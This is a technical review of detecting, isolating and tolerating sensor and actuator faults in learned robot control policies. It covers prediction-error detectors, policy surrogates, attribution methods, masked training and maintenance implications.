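Total prediction error can be misleading even when an actuator is clearly faulty. A weakened motor moves the robot less, and smaller movements are easier to predict, so the error can fall. In simulations, Li and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a faulty run scores higher than a healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the weakest faults, total error scored only 0.44 to 0.60. ACTUS scored up to 0.38 higher, and its results were within 0.05 of those predicted from theory.

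ACTUS was also tested on a real robot arm whose base joint was turned 10 degrees away from its reported angle. This is in effect a constant sensor bias, because the joint readings did not show the error. Using a wrist camera, ACTUS estimated the offset at 10.1 degrees, and correcting for it cut the arm's reaching error from 36–38 millimetres to 3–5.5 millimetres.

The method needs a list of possible faults, and it has not been tested on sensor faults in general. The model's errors also vary between sessions. Li and colleagues prove that without a healthy reference from the same session, a fault smaller than this variation can't be detected, however many runs the session contains.

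### How detectors compare by type of fault

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of change in a simulated lunar lander. The best detector depended on the kind of change.

| Change | Best detector | AUROC | Healthy readings flagged when catching 95% of faulty ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in readings | Rolling statistics | 0.999 | 0% |
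| Readings randomly drop to zero | Rolling statistics | 0.998 | 0% |
| Readings shift and vary more | Density of normal states | 0.997 | 0.6% |
| Engine command sticks | Density of normal states | 0.919 | 51% |
| Dynamics change gradually | Learned prediction | 0.869 | 49% |
| Readings arrive late | Learned prediction | 0.697 | 85% |

*Selected results from Mittag and colleagues. "Learned prediction" is a group of networks that predict the next state from the current state and action.*

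In the benchmark, "stuck actuator" is a fault in the lander's engines and "gradual drift" is a change in how the lander moves, so neither involves a faulty sensor. The shifted readings are the closest match to a sensor bias, but the shift can be as large as two standard deviations of the lander's normal motion, affects every reading at once and comes with extra noise. Delayed readings are the closest match to a frozen sensor. They were also among the hardest to detect, because each one is a normal reading from up to ten steps earlier.

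Learned prediction had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but the slowest alarms. It raised an alarm when its error exceeded the highest error in healthy validation data, which took an average of 272 of the 334 available steps. A detector based on rolling statistics took 49 steps.

The sensor tests were also easier than real operation because Mittag and colleagues altered the readings after each flight, so the policy never acted on them. In a real control loop, the policy would steer a biased reading back towards its target, which would make the readings look more normal.

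### Drifting readings

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested drift directly by adding a growing error to the velocity readings of four simulated walking robots. The world model was a simple network without memory that predicted the next readings from the current ones and the action. In each case, the detector went from almost never catching the drift to almost always catching it over a narrow range of drift rates. For one robot, the threshold was between 0.0003 and 0.004 per step, depending on the detector's settings. Making the network larger reduced its prediction errors but barely changed the threshold.

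Each test lasted only 700 steps after the drift began, so a drift below the threshold might have been detected in a longer test. By the end of a run, a drift of 0.004 per step had grown to 2.8, which may have pushed the readings well outside the training data. Readings that far out would be easier to detect than the change at each step.

None of the detectors detected an error that swung slowly up and down, even when it reached 0.5. A likely reason is that the network predicts each reading from the previous one, and both contain almost the same error. With a swing of 0.5 over 100 steps, the error changes by at most 0.03 between consecutive readings. A constant compass bias doesn't show up in the compass–gyroscope residual for the same reason. Hong attributes the missed detections to positive and negative errors cancelling, but the detectors used squared errors, which don't cancel.

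Detection can also come too late. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, fell about 25 steps after a drift of 0.05 per step began, before any detector gave an alarm. Hopper fell in about half the runs even with almost no drift, so it was a fragile test case.

Hong found that CUSUM gave false alarms in more than 95 percent of healthy runs and concluded that such methods are fundamentally unsuited to world-model errors. Results from Li and colleagues suggest the problem is calibration. They ran a likelihood-ratio change test on their own model's errors, after adjusting for the correlation found in healthy runs, and kept false alarms at 5 percent.

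Another option is to let the model adapt. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) simulates a gradual change in the relation between the state and the readings, as would happen with a sensor losing its calibration. Surprise rose and triggered an update to the part of the model that relates readings to the state, which corrected the state estimate. A controller without the update stayed off target. Updating the sensor model was the right response because the plant did not change in this test. If a heavy load had caused the surprise instead, the same update would have made the model of a healthy sensor inaccurate.

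## Can a fault be diagnosed by modelling the policy instead of the plant?

Parity relations, observers and world models all describe how the plant behaves. Ziegler and colleagues instead fitted a simple model to the actions of a frozen walking policy, then used it to identify the sensor responsible when a fault disturbed those actions. The method needs neither the policy's weights nor the robot's equations of motion.

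### Splitting an action among the sensors

The simple model is called a *surrogate* because it imitates the policy. Walking repeats, so much of each action depends only on the *phase* of the gait, meaning how far the robot is through its stride. The surrogate treats the rest of the action as a sum of corrections, one for each sensor:

action ≈ g(φ) + h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

Here φ is the phase, g(φ) is the regular gait and hᵢ is the correction that sensor i causes.

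The gap between the surrogate's action and the policy's action is no use as a residual. Both receive the same false reading, so a good surrogate makes the same mistake as the policy. The monitor has to compare each correction with its normal value instead. A basic score of this kind is

scoreᵢ = average of |hᵢ − h̄ᵢ(φ)| / σᵢ over recent samples

where h̄ᵢ(φ) is the average correction at that phase in healthy walking and σᵢ is its normal spread. The sensor with the highest score is the suspect.

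The monitor then corrects the suspect sensor's reading before it reaches the policy, either by subtracting an estimated bias or by substituting the healthy value for that phase. Unlike subtraction, substitution discards the sensor's information about the robot's actual motion, so the policy can no longer use that sensor to react to a stumble. Substitution lost less information in the F100 engine's controller, because the remaining sensors kept correcting the substitute values.

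### Results on a simulated robot

Ziegler and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, with a set of sensor faults. They compared 640 episodes with and without repair.

| Repair | Episodes with successful walking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 259 | 40% |
| Sensor identified online, during the walk | 382 | 60% |
| Sensor identified offline | 429 | 67% |

Offline diagnosis added 170 successful episodes, but 211 still failed. These totals don't show how many of the failures came from identifying the wrong sensor and how many from an inadequate repair.

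Online diagnosis added 123. An online monitor has to identify the faulty sensor while the robot is walking, so it can't help if the robot falls first.

The online test did not trigger in any of 64 fault-free episodes, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6 percent of episodes, at 95 percent confidence.

Ziegler and colleagues describe the set of faults as partly screened, so the success rates may not hold for naturally occurring faults. All the tests took place in simulation, and the main results come from a single policy.

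### Why an accurate surrogate can fail

Ziegler and colleagues also tried a surrogate made of *boosted trees*, a standard method that sums the outputs of many small decision trees. It predicted the policy's actions on healthy data about as well as the additive surrogate did, but repairs based on it were not detectably better than doing nothing.

One likely reason is that healthy sensor readings are correlated. During a regular stride, a joint's angle, its speed and the foot contacts all follow the phase of the stride, so a model can predict the policy's action accurately while relying on a different sensor from the one the policy uses. Which sensor the model relies on matters only when a fault breaks this pattern. Accuracy on healthy data is therefore a poor way to choose a surrogate for diagnosis, and testing with injected faults is better.

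An engineer who has the policy's weights may not need a surrogate, because the policy's gradient shows how much each action would change if one reading changed slightly. *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations* (2023) used related methods to show how much camera features and joint readings contributed to a robot arm's motor torques, but did not use them to diagnose faults.

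Ziegler and colleagues used gradients as a baseline. Separately fitted surrogates improved walking on two other four-legged robots, the Go1 and the ANYmal C, but gradients that accounted for gait phase did better. The surrogate is therefore most clearly useful for policies whose weights are unavailable.

### The input that changed the action may be correct

A model of the policy shows which reading changed the action. It doesn't show whether that reading is false. The wheeled robot makes the difference easy to calculate, because its steering formula is already a sum of two corrections:

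command = 4 × (target − compass reading) − 4 × gyroscope reading

On a straight run with healthy sensors, both corrections average zero. Sensor noise gives the compass correction a standard deviation of about 0.04 radians per second squared and the gyroscope correction one of 0.08.

| Cause | Compass correction | Gyroscope correction | Sensor with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass bias of 0.1 rad | 0 | 0 | Neither |
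| Gyroscope bias of 0.05 rad/s | +0.2 (5 standard deviations) | −0.2 (2.5 standard deviations) | Compass |
| Dragging wheel, both sensors healthy | +0.2 (5 standard deviations) | 0 | Compass |

*Average corrections after the robot has settled, in radians per second squared. The dragging wheel slows the robot's turning by 0.2 in the same units.*

Feedback hides the compass bias completely. In the other two cases, the score identifies the compass as faulty even though it is healthy. The gyroscope bias pushes the robot off course, the compass correctly measures the error, and the correction from the compass grows until it balances the correction from the gyroscope.

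Repairing the wrong sensor makes matters worse. Suppose the gyroscope has the bias and the monitor replaces the compass reading with its normal value, which is the target. The command then depends only on the gyroscope, and the robot keeps turning at 0.05 radians per second. If the monitor instead subtracts an apparent compass bias of −0.05 radians, the robot's heading error doubles to 0.1 radians.

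The compass–gyroscope residual distinguishes the last two cases, because the gyroscope bias shifts it by 30 standard deviations over a ten-second window and the dragging wheel doesn't shift it. A shift shows that a sensor is faulty, but not which one.

A walking robot may suit the policy model better, because in a regular gait every reading has a normal value at each phase. The improvement in walking suggests that the faulty sensor often produces the most abnormal correction. But a heavy load or a weak motor can also change the gait, and therefore the readings of healthy sensors. This kind of monitor therefore has to be tested with healthy sensors on a robot whose load or motor strength has changed, as well as with faulty sensors.

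A second measurement helps to separate these causes. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) proves that some causes of an anomaly can't be distinguished using only one data channel. On synthetic data, its method correctly attributed 91.2 percent of detected events with one channel and 99.0 percent with two.

*Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) combines the policy with a simulator of the plant. It defines a diagnosis problem as a run whose recorded states are unlikely given both. This restores the check on the plant's motion but again requires a plant model. The paper's benchmark changes the actions an agent carries out and does not include false sensor readings.

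### Attribution methods as fault isolators

The surrogate is one of a class of *attribution methods*, which divide a model's output among its inputs. Engineers have also applied these methods to models that predict sensor readings, to try to find which sensor caused an alarm.

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) tested whether prediction errors can identify which sensor or actuator was manipulated, using 156 known manipulations in two water systems and a simulated chemical plant. Neural networks predicted the next readings, and a large total error raised an alarm. The signal with the largest error was the manipulated one in only 24 to 39 percent of detected cases, depending on the network. More elaborate attribution methods did no better at the moment of the alarm.

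Healthy signals that responded to the manipulation were a major cause of the mistakes. In one case, a false reading from a chemical sensor made a water-treatment plant shut down part of its process. The sensor's own prediction error was too small to raise an alarm, so the alarm came more than 100 seconds later, when many other signals had moved away from their predicted values. The robot's compass causes the same kind of mistake in the policy model when the gyroscope is biased.

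Attribution was much more accurate when the data began at the start of the manipulation. One method, LEMNA, ranked the manipulated signal in the top 11 percent on average with that data, compared with the top 25 percent when it used the data just before the alarm. An operator doesn't know when a manipulation started, but a CUSUM or GLR test can estimate it. Small manipulations remained harder to attribute, so mild sensor faults probably would be too.

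Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, found a more basic problem with several popular methods. They proved that these methods explain the model's prediction f(x), and not its error f(x) − y, where y is the measured value. *Integrated gradients*, for example, adds up the effect of moving an input from a chosen baseline to its present value. For a model that is a sum of separate terms, the result for input i is

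fᵢ(present value) − fᵢ(baseline)

The attribution does not use the measurement y, so it is the same whether the prediction was right or wrong. For the robot's steering formula, with the target as the baseline, this method gives exactly the compass correction, 4 × (target − compass reading). Idé and Abe instead calculate how much each input would have to change to make the measured value as likely as possible.

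Correlated sensors cause further trouble. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, averages the effect of adding one input to every possible group of the others. For two sensors it is

φ₁ = ½ × v(1) + ½ × [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

where v measures how unusual a set of readings is. The first term is how unusual sensor 1's reading is by itself, and the second is how unusual it is given sensor 2's reading. If sensor 2 is badly wrong, a correct reading from sensor 1 looks very unusual next to it. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and a fault only in sensor 2. As the fault grew, the probability that the test flagged the healthy sensor 1 approached one.

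Comparing the two values avoids this mistake, because φ₂ − φ₁ = v(2) − v(1). But v(1) and v(2) only measure how unusual each reading is by itself, which amounts to a range check and is useless against a fault that keeps readings within their normal range. *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization* (Fang and Blum, 2026) proves that, when the test has full knowledge of the fault's statistics, the Shapley value does better than the simpler score if two sensors have a strong positive correlation and worse if the correlation is strongly negative.

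### Which correction restores agreement?

Process engineers had already encountered this problem with *contribution plots*, which attribute an alarm to sensors according to the size of their residuals. A fault in one sensor also raises the residuals of healthy ones, an effect known as *smearing*. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (Cartocci, Costante and colleagues, 2022) compared these plots with *reconstruction-based contributions*, a method that calculates, for each sensor, the correction that would best restore the normal relations among all the readings.

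If r = Mx is the part of the readings x that violates those relations, the two scores for sensor i are

contribution plot: rᵢ²

reconstruction: rᵢ² / Mᵢᵢ

Dividing by Mᵢᵢ accounts for some sensors' residuals responding more strongly to their own faults. When a single sensor fault is the only deviation, no healthy sensor can then score higher than the faulty one, which the contribution plot does not guarantee.

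Cartocci and colleagues tested contribution plots and reconstruction on recorded flights of a light aircraft with 18 sensors. When the airspeed reading had a bias of 2 metres per second, the contribution plot identified the right sensor in 29 percent of samples and reconstruction in 65 percent. Reconstruction reached 99 percent when it used the past second of readings and a different measure of deviation. With a bias of 1 metre per second, basic reconstruction did worse than the contribution plot (22 percent against 30 percent) because errors in the learned relations were about as large as the fault.

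They also added a counter that rises by 0.01 for the top-scoring sensor and falls by 0.005 for the others, the same two-to-one ratio as in the aircraft voter. The counter raised the best method's accuracy from 67 to 94 percent for a bias of 0.75 metres per second. In these tests, they assumed each fault was detected immediately. They added the biases to recorded data, so the autopilot never reacted to them.

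### Whether a fault matters to the policy

Modelling the policy is more useful for predicting how much harm a known fault will do than for diagnosing one. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, studied policies that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. Their model estimates how much the risk of failure would fall if one image problem, such as fog or poor lighting, disappeared.

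In simulation, the model detected the problems with over 99 percent accuracy. A simpler network and the stronger of the general-purpose vision-language models tested also exceeded 90 percent, but they were much worse at estimating how much harm the problems did. On a real arm that had to put a cube in a bowl, near-darkness raised the failure rate by 96 percentage points, which matched the model's estimate. An extra object on the table raised it by only 4 points, and the model had estimated 3.

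Scoring each problem separately can also miss their combined effect. For one policy in simulation, the model estimated that correcting only the lighting would cut the risk of failure by 4 percentage points, correcting only the camera's viewpoint by 19, and correcting both by 86, close to the measured 85. Either problem alone was enough to make the policy fail, so repairing one sensor at a time could appear to have almost no benefit.

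The model learned from labelled runs with each type of problem, including runs that failed, and it covers only those types. Sobolewski and colleagues did not test a frozen camera or slow drift. For sensor faults, an engineer could use a plant-based residual to show that a reading is false and a model like this one to decide whether the robot must stop.

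## Does training with faulty sensors make diagnosis unnecessary?

A policy trained with faulty sensors may learn to cope with them, so no software has to detect or identify a fault while the robot is working. Control engineers call this *passive* fault tolerance, in which one fixed controller performs acceptably under every fault in a given set. *Active* fault tolerance diagnoses the fault and then adapts the controller or its inputs, as the F100 engine's software did.

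Passive tolerance needs no alarm threshold, so a false alarm can't switch off a healthy sensor, and the policy doesn't have to wait for a diagnosis. However, a passive system may have to rely a little less on every sensor all the time, while an active system can rely fully on a sensor until it fails and then ignore it.

### How memory can stand in for a diagnosis

Suppose the robot's compass reading jumps by 0.1 radians. A policy that receives only the latest readings can't tell the jump from a real heading error, but one that receives the last second of readings can, because the gyroscope recorded no turn. If training includes many such jumps, the policy earns more reward by discounting the compass after each one. Once a jump is more than a second old, the policy needs a hidden state to keep track of it.

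In the ideal case, the policy weighs up every possible fault. Let pᵢ be the probability of fault i given all the readings and actions so far, and Qᵢ(a) the future reward to expect from action a if that fault is present. The best action is the one that maximises

p₁Q₁(a) + p₂Q₂(a) + … + pₙQₙ(a)

Multiple-model estimation explicitly calculates the probability of each fault. A trained network only has to output the action, so even if its hidden state contains something like these probabilities, they are unlabelled.

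A policy with memory doesn't necessarily use it this way. *MEMBOT* (2025), which trains a shared memory network for robots with intermittent sensing, notes that few earlier studies had tested sensor dropout directly. Most relied on the memory to provide some robustness.

### Training with flagged failures

The simplest way to prepare a policy for faulty sensors is to hide sensors at random during training. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017) did this for navigation policies, and one of its tests assumed that the system had already detected the sensor malfunction.

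Peri, Pandit and colleagues applied the idea to Cassie, a two-legged robot, in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies* (2024). During training they set randomly chosen joint readings to zero and gave the policy an extra input for each sensor, 1 for working and 0 for failed. They then disabled up to four sensors on the real robot and commanded it to walk 2.43 metres, which should take 9.7 seconds.

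The robot fell under an ordinary policy when either shin sensor failed. Under the policy with masked training, it kept walking with all four sensors out and covered the distance in 7.7 seconds. That is about 27 percent too fast, but the robot was nearly as fast under the ordinary policy with healthy sensors. Each figure is an average of only two trials. In simulation, masked training also did better than a separate network that filled in the missing reading from the previous ten steps.

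Peri and colleagues assume that the robot knows which sensors have failed, and they never hid the sensors that the low-level controller needs. Their policy therefore replaces the accommodation step, but a separate method, such as Zollicoffer and colleagues' surprise-based selection, still has to find the faulty sensor.

Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, tested which kind of memory works best when sensor readings are missing. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train policies for four simulated walking and running robots. One policy had no memory, and others used recurrent networks, state-space models (recurrent networks built around a linear memory update) or a Transformer, which weighs each reading in a stored window. Each sensor's readings were missing about 39 percent of the time.

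The Transformer had the highest median score on all four robots. The recurrent and state-space policies usually did no better than the policy without memory, which was often the best when every sensor worked.

At the paper's settings, an outage lasts about 1.1 steps on average, although the paper calls these failures persistent. The Transformer could therefore usually find a good reading one or two steps back. If a compass had frozen ten minutes ago, the window would contain no good reading from it. The failed inputs were also zeroed and flagged, as on Cassie.

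Vogt-Lowell and colleagues also prove a bound on the lost reward. Its main term is

average loss ≤ [L_Q × L_π / (1 − γ)] × Σ (share of time sensor i is out × average size of its reading)

L_π limits how much the action changes when a reading changes, L_Q limits how much future reward changes with the action, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The proof assumes a smooth policy that acts on the current observation alone, so it doesn't cover the Transformer that did best. It also assumes that readings are bounded, that a failed sensor gives zero, and that outages end and are independent of the plant's state. A stuck compass violates several of these assumptions because it may never recover, it gives a plausible heading instead of zero, and its error grows as the robot turns.

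### Readings that are silently wrong

A policy that copes with flagged failures may still fail with a biased or frozen sensor, because it gets no sign that the reading is false. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of failure in *From Faults to Features*. Their network estimates a racing car's sideways velocity from one second of readings from 11 sensors. Before training it on that task, they trained it to reconstruct the original readings from partly corrupted ones. For one version of the network, they corrupted readings only by replacing them with their average, which amounts to zeroing them. For another, they also used constant offsets and random noise.

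The version trained only on zeroed readings performed best when a reading was replaced by its average. With a biased sensor on an unfamiliar track, it did worse than a network trained without sensor faults. The version trained with offsets handled biases best, and it also handled a doubled reading, a fault that was not in its training.

The team then used a similar network on a modified Lexus to estimate the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel for a conventional controller. They injected noise, bias and average-value faults into one wheel-speed sensor at a time. With the ordinary network, the safety driver had to intervene on the first attempt and the car crossed the virtual track limits on the second, while the car stayed stable with the prepared network. Wheel speed may be an easy case, because the other three wheels provide a check. When the sensor for the car's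 forward speed failed, the car was unstable even with the prepared network.

In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) later tested three kinds of robust training on nine recorded datasets, from air quality to battery charge. They applied ten types of fault, including bias, drift and a stuck reading, to one sensor at a time.

| Training | Healthy sensors | One silently faulty sensor |
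|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| Sensors hidden at random | 1.27 | 1.88 |
| Worst-case small errors added | 1.33 | 1.66 |
| Reconstruction of faulty readings | 1.20 | 1.53 |

*Average estimation error, where 1 is the ordinary network's error with healthy sensors. Calculated from the benchmark's averages.*

Masked training, which hides sensors at random during training, made the network about 10 percent less accurate under silent faults than ordinary training did. But when a perfect detector found the faulty sensor and replaced its reading with the average, the same network's error was 1.31, barely above its error with no faults. Masked training therefore works better with fault detection than alone.

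The table also shows that all three methods raised the error with healthy sensors by 20 to 33 percent. This increase isn't inevitable, since in the 2025 car study the network trained with faults was as accurate as the ordinary one on the unfamiliar track and more accurate on the familiar one.

For policies that use cameras, a black image is close to a flagged failure, while a frozen image is a silent failure. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested both on simulated robot arms with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, and found that freezing was worse. For the first second after the wrist camera froze, the arm's commands were almost the same as normal, because the old image was still nearly right. Within about four seconds, the direction of the commands was almost unrelated to the normal direction.

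Training one policy with black images in a fifth of its examples raised its success rate from 2.7 to 53 percent when the fixed camera froze, and from 0 to 30 percent when the wrist camera froze. The success rate with working cameras was about 95 percent, so the training only partly protected the policy against frozen images, which it had not included. In a version without joint readings, the training made the robot exceed its joint speed limits less often when the wrist camera froze, but increased the share of steps in which it touched objects other than its target from 6 to 10 percent.

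A policy can also keep learning after the fault. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026), policies trained with hidden sensors couldn't move when one reading shifted, as it might after a hard impact. With continued training switched on, two of the policies recovered almost to their original performance. This is a form of active tolerance that adapts without identifying the fault.

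### What a readable fault estimate costs

*Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* measures the effect of requiring a policy to also produce a diagnosis. A simulated floating robot with eight thrusters had to reach a point and stay within 5 centimetres of it for 50 steps. Up to four thrusters were weak, dead or stuck open.

PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict future reward, and uses its predictions to adjust the policy. Engineers discard the critic after training, so it can use information the robot will never have. Here, some critics received the true condition of every thruster.

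| Policy | Success with four faults |
|---|---|
| Trained without faults | 4.8% |
| Memory, ordinary critic | At most 4.0% |
| No memory, informed critic | 66.4% |
| Memory, informed critic | 70.2% |
| Informed critic, untrained fault estimator | 64.4% |
| Informed critic, readable fault estimate | About 59% |
| Policy told the true faults | 82.4% |

The policy with a readable fault estimate scored 11 percentage points lower than the best policy without one. But the best policy also had a recurrent memory, while the other passed its last 32 observations through an estimator network. The score was 6 points lower even when that network kept its random starting weights, so training it to output the faults accounts for only the other 5.

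Accurate diagnosis would still have helped. A policy given the true faults beat the best policy without fault information by 12 points, and by 28 when all four faulty thrusters were dead. The experiment therefore shows that one imperfect estimator hurt performance, not that policies do better without fault information.

Memory added only about 4 points with an informed critic and nothing without one, so most of the tolerance came from a fixed way of acting that works under many faults. Such a policy may transfer poorly to sensor faults, because ordinary feedback can correct the error from a weak thruster while the position readings are still correct, but it creates the error when a position sensor is biased.

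### When two faults look the same

A policy computes its next action from its history of readings and actions. If two faults produce the same history, the policy acts the same way under both, however large its memory and however long its training. If the faults require different actions, the policy must act wrongly under at least one of them.

The robot's compass drift of 0.001 radians per second and gyroscope bias of −0.001 are such a pair. After 100 seconds, the compass heading is 0.1 radians higher than the heading from the summed gyroscope readings. Suppose the policy steers by a weighted average of the two, with weight c on the compass. The size of its heading error is

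0.1 × c if the compass is drifting

0.1 × (1 − c) if the gyroscope is biased

No value of c makes both errors smaller than 0.05, and the gap keeps growing. Training sets c according to how often each fault occurs in the simulator. If gyroscope biases are three times as common as compass drift there, minimising the average squared error gives c = 0.75, which leaves a robot with a drifting compass 0.075 radians off course. If compass drift is the more common fault on real robots, this value of c is too high.

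A separate monitor receives the same readings, so it has the same limit. Both designs need another sensor or a test motion. A policy could in principle learn to make test motions if the reward justified the interruption. The thruster study suggests that a stuck-open thruster may also require deliberate test motions, since ordinary movement may not reveal it.

One reply is that many faults don't need to be isolated. In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023), a policy trained with random values from one sensor learned to ignore it, so a failure of that sensor no longer affected the policy. This works if the task can be done without the sensor, but the wheeled robot needs its only compass to hold a heading for an hour.

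A policy can also learn to act cautiously when its readings conflict. Suppose the reward for continuing is 1 if the policy's guess about the fault is right and −10 if it is wrong, while the reward for stopping is 0. Training on average reward then favours stopping whenever the chance of a wrong guess exceeds one in eleven. The engineer has to choose these rewards and include conflicting readings in training.

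Stopping isn't always safe, however. When Peri and colleagues cut Cassie's power during a squat, the robot fell over. A cautious controller may also leave the underlying error in place. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* simulated gradual sensor drift and found that a controller designed for robustness stayed within its constraints but couldn't correct the bias in its state estimate.

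### Someone still has to repair the sensor

When a policy tolerates a fault well, the people who maintain the robot may not notice the fault. Cassie walked with four failed sensors, and a technician watching it might have seen nothing wrong. Peri and colleagues describe the aim as "best-effort control until repairs can be made", but someone has to know which part to replace before the repair can be made.

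Delay in detecting a tolerated fault matters because the fault uses up the safety margin. Suppose a robot can work with any two of three sensors, and each sensor lasts 1,000 days on average. If a technician replaces a failed sensor within a day, the chance that a second one fails before the replacement is about 0.2 percent. If nobody notices the first failure for six months, the chance of a second failure in that time is about 30 percent.

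*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the largest change in a sensor's behaviour that keeps a policy's expected reward above a chosen level. An engineer could use this maximum to decide how much calibration drift to allow before servicing a sensor, but would still have to measure the drift.

Diagnosis can run separately from the policy. In the thruster study, the readable estimate was one of the policy's inputs, so its errors could affect the robot's actions. An engineer could instead leave the policy unchanged and run an estimator or a parity check beside it, using the result only to inform the maintenance crew. The policy's success rate would stay the same, and a wrong diagnosis would lead to an unnecessary inspection instead of a failed run.
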